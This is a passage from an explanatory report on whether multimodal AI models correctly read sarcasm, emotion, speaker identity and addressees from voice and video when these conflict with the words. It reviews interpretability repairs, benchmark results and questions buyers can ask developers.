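Cho and colleagues then tried to strengthen the audio with back-patching, a method that requires no training. They ran the model once and saved the numbers for the audio tokens from a later layer, such as layer 15. They then ran it again and inserted those numbers into an earlier layer, such as layer 4. They wanted to give the rest of the network a more fully processed version of the recording before the text determined the answer.

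Across eight languages, the repair raised the share of answers that followed the recording from 30% to 46% in Qwen2-Audio and from 41% to 48% in Ultravox. The gains in English were smaller, at 10 and 3 points respectively. The best layers differed between languages and kinds of conflict, and the team chose them using a small part of the data. After the repair, both models still followed the text slightly more often than the audio on average.

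The October study repeated the English test of back-patching on Qwen2-Audio, using newly synthesised voices and the published layers. On 300 items, the share of answers that followed the recording rose only from 20.7% to 21.3%, because back-patching corrected 14 answers but made 12 correct ones wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the change, −2.7 to +4.0 points, is well below the 10-point gain that Cho and colleagues reported for English. Back-patching is therefore not yet a reliable fix, and the October researchers suspect that it depends heavily on matching the layers to the recordings.

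Back-patching did not help with false claims about emotion or the speaker's sex. It had also failed on literal speech, so the October team draws no conclusion about whether literal and emotional conflicts involve the same mechanism. Multiplying the audio tokens' numbers by five did not help either, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary items from 100% to 10%.

The October team trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal numbers, to test whether the relevant information had reached the model. The probe identified the speaker's sex perfectly, both from the later layers of the audio encoder and from the input to the language model. The team concludes that the model's failures are not failures of perception. The evidence supports this conclusion well for sex but less well for emotion, which is harder to recognise. Qwen2-Audio still identified 54% of emotions from sound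 alone, well above the 12.5% expected from guessing, so at least some emotional information reached the language model.

### Do the same mechanisms apply to beliefs and intentions?

The studies described so far used captions, questions about speakers, changed words or emotion labels, so applying their results to beliefs and intentions is an inference. Two studies have looked inside models as they answered questions about beliefs or goals, but neither traces information from a facial expression or tone of voice through the network to the answer.

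Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, made simple animations of characters moving between rooms. In one version of each story, an open door lets a character see where someone else goes. In the other, the door is closed, and the character is left with a false belief. LLaVA-NeXT-Video received the animation and a text that included what the characters could perceive. Probes on many of its attention heads could distinguish correct statements about a character's belief from incorrect ones.

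The team then shifted the outputs of those heads in the direction the probes associated with correct beliefs. The share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly rose from 0.8% to 22.0%. Two independent random guesses would both be right 25% of the time. The original model seems to have given matching answers to both versions, so the improvement may have come partly from giving matching answers less often. Its average accuracy on single questions rose from 48% to 58%, where guessing would score 50%. The experiment shows that these heads affect answers about beliefs, but it doesn't show whether the relevant information came from the animation or the text.

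Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the descriptions in *Video-Only ToM*. Their questions come from a test called EgoToM and are about the person wearing the camera in real first-person videos. A model must infer that person's goal, belief or next action from 24 frames, with no sound or transcript.

The researchers adjusted the attention heads in two ways. They derived the visual adjustment by comparing the model's internal numbers for normal frames with those for frames they had altered to mislead it, and the answer adjustment by comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question. The table shows the percentage of questions Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly.

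| | Goals | Beliefs | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.9 | 35.6 | 31.1 |
| Visual adjustment | 88.9 | 35.6 | 33.2 |
| Answer adjustment | 88.4 | 40.6 | 37.5 |
| Both adjustments | 88.9 | 42.0 | 37.6 |
| People | 88 | 72 | 78 |

The visual adjustment did not improve accuracy on beliefs, while the answer adjustment raised it by five points. The results for LLaVA-NeXT-Video were similar, although the visual adjustment raised its accuracy on goals from 61.5% to 73.2%. To infer beliefs, these two models seem to need something that a stronger visual signal does not provide, so blocking a competing input, as in the captioning study, might do little for questions about beliefs.

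However, the answer adjustment may not have improved the models' reasoning about minds. Liu and colleagues derived it from correct and incorrect answers to 30% of the questions in the same test, so it may partly reflect how correct answers tend to differ in wording from incorrect ones. They do not report a score without the video, which would help separate these explanations.

Researchers could test this directly with the office scene by recording "Great, thanks" in a flat voice and a cheerful one, while keeping the picture and the transcript the same, including the remark about the concert tickets. If a model recognised the sarcasm only in the flat version, they could block the path from those audio tokens to the question and see whether the answer changed. Blocking the same path should not change the answer to a question about the day of the presentation, because the transcript already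 gives the day.

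## How far can a model's reading of people be trusted?

A single accuracy score is a poor guide, because the words alone are enough to interpret most scenes. Suppose words and manner (face, voice and gestures) agree in 90% of scenes, and a system interprets 85% of those scenes correctly but only 30% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.90 × 85% + 0.10 × 30%, or 79.5%. A second system that interprets 80% of both kinds correctly has almost the same overall accuracy, but it is much more reliable when words and manner disagree.

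| | Words and manner agree | They disagree | Ordinary mix, 10% disagree | Complaints line, 40% disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 85% | 30% | 79.5% | 63% |
| Second system | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

On an ordinary test, the two systems score equally well. On a complaints line where many callers sound angrier than their words suggest, the first system would be wrong more than a third of the time. It also fails in the cases where people most need help, since few need software to read someone whose expression matches her words, such as a smiling colleague who says she is happy.

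Testers could easily miss this weakness. A test of 200 ordinary scenes would contain only about 20 in which a speaker's words and manner conflict, and a score of 30% on those 20 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 50%.

### Where relying on words is risky

The experiments support some warnings better than others. The table lists situations in which a system that mainly follows the words should make mistakes.

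| Situation | Likely mistake | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Taking "great" as approval | Tested: four voice systems enrolled a sarcastic volunteer every time |
| Reassurance from someone in distress | Believing "I'm fine" | Tested, mostly with acted or synthetic voices |
| Politeness | Taking courteous words for contentment | Partly tested: models missed mild frustration in a synthetic voice, which people also found hard to hear |
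| Deliberate concealment | Accepting the cover story | Mostly inferred: video did not help models spot lies, but the clips may have contained few signs of lying |
| Silence | Missing a reaction, or treating a bystander as a participant | Partly tested, with mime and first-person video |
| Wrong transcript | Repeating the error | Tested for facts such as numbers, inferred for mental states |
| Several speakers | Attributing a remark to the wrong person | Tested |

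Relying on words should do little harm when they contain the answer.

| Situation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Questions about what someone said or agreed to | Tested: sound added almost nothing on tasks that the words usually settle |
| Motives and plans that people discuss openly | Partly tested: people reading only the dialogue of group scenes still scored 85.6 |
| Sorting speeches into positive and negative | Tested with human coders, inferred for models |
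| People who put their feelings into words | Inferred |

In *MOSAIC* (2026), a test of memory in conversational agents, replacing a transcript with the original recording raised scores by only 0.8 points. But the scripts often contained expressions such as "ugh" and "oh wow", which reveal the speaker's tone in writing. A transcript is enough when the words convey the feeling, so the result doesn't show whether the model could detect the same feeling from the voice if the words were neutral.

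### Who is speaking, and to whom?

A model that can't tell who spoke can't track who knows what. In the office scene, the woman told a friend about her concert tickets. If a model attributes that remark to her colleague, it will conclude that he knew about the concert when he moved the presentation, and will mistake an innocent clash of dates for a deliberate slight.

*SocialOmni*, from March 2026, tests whether models can identify who is speaking in a conversation, judge whether a particular person should speak next, and produce what that person should say. It has 2,000 questions about who is speaking and 200 scenes for the other two tasks. Three language models graded the replies out of 100. The table shows some of the 11 models tested.

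| Model | Input | Who is speaking | When to speak | Quality of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | Video and sound | 74.7% | 58.0% | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | Video and sound | 67.7% | 56.0% | 67.8 |
| VITA-1.5 | Video and sound | 32.1% | 65.5% | 48.4 |
| GPT-4o | Transcript and frames | 35.1% | 50.5% | 77.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Frames only | 45.4% | 52.0% | 21.6 |

Each "who" question has four options that combine a right or wrong speaker with a right or wrong line of dialogue. A model that recognised the line but guessed the speaker would score 50%. Only the two Qwen3 models did better. The interface that the researchers used did not pass sound to the four Gemini models, so their scores are weak evidence of how Gemini normally performs.

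Qwen3-Omni seems to have identified speakers mainly from sound. It scored 71.5% with sound alone and 37.1% with video alone, and adding video to sound raised its score by only about three points. It may often have matched a man's or woman's voice to the description in an answer option.

The models' scores for judging when to speak are less impressive than they look. The person should speak in 64% of the scenes, so a model that always answered "yes" would do nearly as well as VITA-1.5, the best of the 11 models.

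GPT-4o wrote the best replies despite doing badly at identifying speakers, so a fluent, fitting reply is weak evidence that a model has kept track of who is who. Its replies scored 79.0 with the transcript alone and 26.1 with the frames alone, so they depended almost entirely on the dialogue. Qwen3-Omni's replies were better with sound alone (59.5) than with sound and video (44.5).

The automatic grading also has limits. Three people rated 200 of the replies without knowing which model wrote them, and their ratings broadly matched the language models' grades except for VITA-1.5. On 29 of its replies, people gave an average of 10.9 and the language models gave 41.7. VITA-1.5 had ranked first on a score that combined the quality of replies with willingness to speak, but it probably would not have with human graders.

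Sound and video appear, at least at first, to help more in tests on television clips. In *Multimodal Conversation Structure Understanding*, Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2025) asked models who said each line in 200 clips from four American series, including *Friends*. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 51.8% of the time with the transcript and still frames, and 78.6% with video and sound. Its score for identifying the person addressed rose from 36.5 with text alone to 43.4 with frames added and 68.1 with text, video and sound.

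Chang and colleagues labeled the faces on screen with the characters' names. When they replaced the names with random letters, Gemini's accuracy at identifying speakers fell from 78.6% to 13.7%. A simple rule that assigned each line to the face most often on screen scored 34.7%. The model could still identify which line was a reply to which, so it could still follow the conversation. It may have relied on what it had learned about famous characters in training, or it may have had trouble using letters as names. If it relied on its training, the 78.6% score is a poor guide to how well it would identify speakers among a user's colleagues.

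A test from November 2026 shows that the problem persists in a much newer model. *MSIU-Bench* (Du, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on recordings of party games and on first-person video from wearable cameras. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, scoring 66.4% on the main tasks. It identified the player who spoke a marked line 69.2% of the time, compared with 28.3% for the largest video-SALMONN model, the best open model overall.

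An accuracy of 69% may be enough for a rough summary, but an inference that depends on several remarks is more likely to be wrong. If errors were independent, Gemini 4 Argon would attribute three remarks in a row correctly about a third of the time (0.692³ = 0.33).

The model had more trouble recognizing changes in who was being spoken to. It identified 25.0% of the changes in which a speaker turned from someone else to the person wearing the camera, and 13.7% of those in which a speaker turned away from the wearer. It also wrongly identified the wearer as taking part in an exchange in 101 of the 150 cases where the wearer was not.

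Du and colleagues then trained a small open model, D-ORCA-8B, on similar questions. Its score on the main tasks rose from 37.6% to 63.0%, close to Gemini's. But on the two tasks that require matching a line to a particular person, its scores rose by less than six points and remained more than 30 points behind Gemini's. A buyer who compared only the overall scores would miss this gap.

Models may make these errors partly because they have trouble connecting words to people. *Multi-speaker Attention Alignment for Multimodal Social Interaction* (2025) reports that adding pictures improved open models' results on social tasks only inconsistently. It also reports that attention between the picture and the words was much weaker in scenes with several speakers than in pictures of objects. This doesn't prove that weak attention causes the errors in these tests, but it is consistent with them.

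### Two models with a blank picture

Some applications need a model to act on its reading of people as well as describe it. Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf tested this in August 2026 with a simulated treasure hunt in which the same model plays two characters (*Belief Without Behavior*). One character knows which of two boxes contains a reward and has to help or mislead the other character. Over ten rounds, both can move, turn and show emotion, and in every third round they also talk.

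The researchers repeated the game with two 8-billion-parameter models, giving them the normal view, a blank picture, or the normal view plus the other character's face. The table shows how often the game reached the ending the instructions should have produced, averaged over four versions of the game.

| Model | Normal view | Blank picture | Normal view and face |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 49.3% | 53.8% | 61.0% |
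| MiniCPM-V4.5-8B | 50.0% | 46.8% | 57.5% |

With about 200 games per condition, chance could easily explain the differences between the normal view and the blank picture. Yan and colleagues conclude that current models of this kind do not meaningfully integrate visual social signals.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The models also received a written list of the characters' positions and directions and some of their emotions, so the picture repeated much of what they already had. They scored no better than 50%, which the researchers treat as chance, so replacing the picture with a blank one could hardly lower their scores.

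The picture did affect InternVL's behaviour, but not usefully. In one version of the game, the informed character's gaze pointed to the reward much more consistently when the picture was blank, scoring 0.54 instead of 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. Seeing the other character's face may have helped. InternVL averaged almost 12 points higher with that view than with the normal one, a gap that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. MiniCPM's smaller gain could be chance.

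None of the 11 vision-language models in the full study played the game reliably, but all were open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The team also did not test people on the game. The results are a good reason not to let a small open model act on body language, but they are not evidence about the leading models.

### Which current models have researchers tested?

Developers release new models faster than researchers test them. The table lists recent models with results on social or vocal cues, and what the researchers varied.

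| Models | Test | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Du and colleagues, November 2026 | Nothing in the main results |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | *PsycheMME*, October 2026 | Nothing |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-Omni | Mangla's calls, September 2026 | Sound or transcript |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Peng and colleagues, November 2026 | Real or synthetic voice; transcript with or without sound |
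| Gemini 3 Pro | *CineMME*, November 2026 | Sound with or without video |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MiniCPM-V4.5 | *PsycheMME*, October 2026 | Question, transcript and video |

Existing research covers sound fairly well but faces poorly. There appear to be no published ablations on social questions for Gemini 4 Argon or for the newest flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so we don't yet know how much these models' social judgements depend on faces and voices.

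High scores with full input do not show whether a model used the video. On *PsycheMME*, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 85.7, Claude Opus 5 82.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol 81.1. The researchers removed inputs only for two smaller models, and one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, got most of its score from the questions and options alone. The leading models may use the video much better than Qwen does, or they may be better at guessing from the wording.

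Results on older models do not show whether newer ones can be trusted. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained far more from sound than the average open model did, so tests of small models may understate what the leading ones can do. Yet in September, Gemini 3.8 Flash still tended to miss quieter states such as resignation. Larger models are also not always better. In Du and colleagues' test, the 32-billion-parameter version of video-SALMONN 2 Pro had a higher overall score than the 4-billion version, but it scored only 22.7% on tracking changes in the conversation, against 37.9% for the smaller one.

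Ablations of the leading models also need careful interpretation. In *OmniAssistBench*, Gemini 3 Pro did better at one kind of reply when it was given only sound than when it was given both sound and video. *OmniAssistBench* attributes this to style, because models given only sound tended to write more colloquially and the graders preferred that.

### What should a developer or buyer ask for?

A buyer should first request separate scores for the question alone, the transcript, and the full input, all from the exact version and interface it will use. Sound was missing from the SocialOmni tests of Gemini, and a company could have the same problem if it pays for a model that accepts audio but connects it through a service that passes on only pictures.

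Developers could publish such scores in model cards, the documents that describe how a model was built and evaluated. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists one for Gemini 4 Argon, updated in October 2026, and one for its Gemini 3.8 Audio models, updated in September. Buyers can check whether a model's card includes results from social tests with inputs removed, and ask for them if it doesn't.

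The second request is for enough scenes in which a speaker's words and manner disagree. About 80 would be enough to measure an accuracy near 30% to within ten points either way. The scenes should come from the setting where the system will be used, with as many speakers as it will normally have to handle and no famous people. The test should also include background voices, because models in *OmniAssistBench* tended to mistake speech in the video for new instructions from the user.

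Even strong models read people better in some settings than in others. Vector Institute's *When AI watches and listens* describes tests on 13 kinds of real conversation. No model performed equally well on all of them, and emergency response and mental-health counselling were especially demanding. Good results on film clips are therefore not enough reason to use a model in either setting.

The third request is a human comparison, in which people answer the same questions from the same inputs. A buyer can then see whether the model misses something that people notice or the scene is unclear. Where possible, the correct answer should include what the person in the scene reported feeling, as well as what observers thought.

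An explanation from the model can't replace these tests. *PsycheMME* used a language model to check whether explanations fitted the evidence in the clip. Of 569 correct answers about when to respond to someone, 283 had explanations that were rated as weakly supported or contradicted by that evidence. Asking the model to point to the moment that supports its answer is a useful check, but it may point to the wrong one. In the Vector Institute tests, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored only 25.4% on locating events in time, and Qwen3-Omni scored 2.8%.

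Agreement among several models doesn't reliably show that an answer is right, either. On the *PsycheMME* questions about timing, the most common answer among eight commercial models was right 57.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the best single model. On 21 questions, at least five of the eight chose the same wrong answer.

Finally, a buyer should ask whether the system expresses uncertainty when the channels disagree. In the office scene, a useful answer would be that the woman accepts the new time in words, but her voice and face suggest she may be unhappy with it, so her colleague should ask her. Testers can measure this by counting how often the system expresses doubt when words and manner disagree, and how often it does so needlessly when they agree.

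If the first system in the invented example referred 80% of the disagreeing scenes and 10% of the agreeing ones to a person, that person would have to check 17 out of 100 scenes. Assuming the system referred right and wrong answers at the same rate within each group, unchecked mistakes on disagreeing scenes would fall from 7 to 1.4. Accuracy would rise only from 79.5% on all 100 scenes to 83.7% on the 83 the system handled alone, so the buyer would need the separate counts to see most of the benefit.
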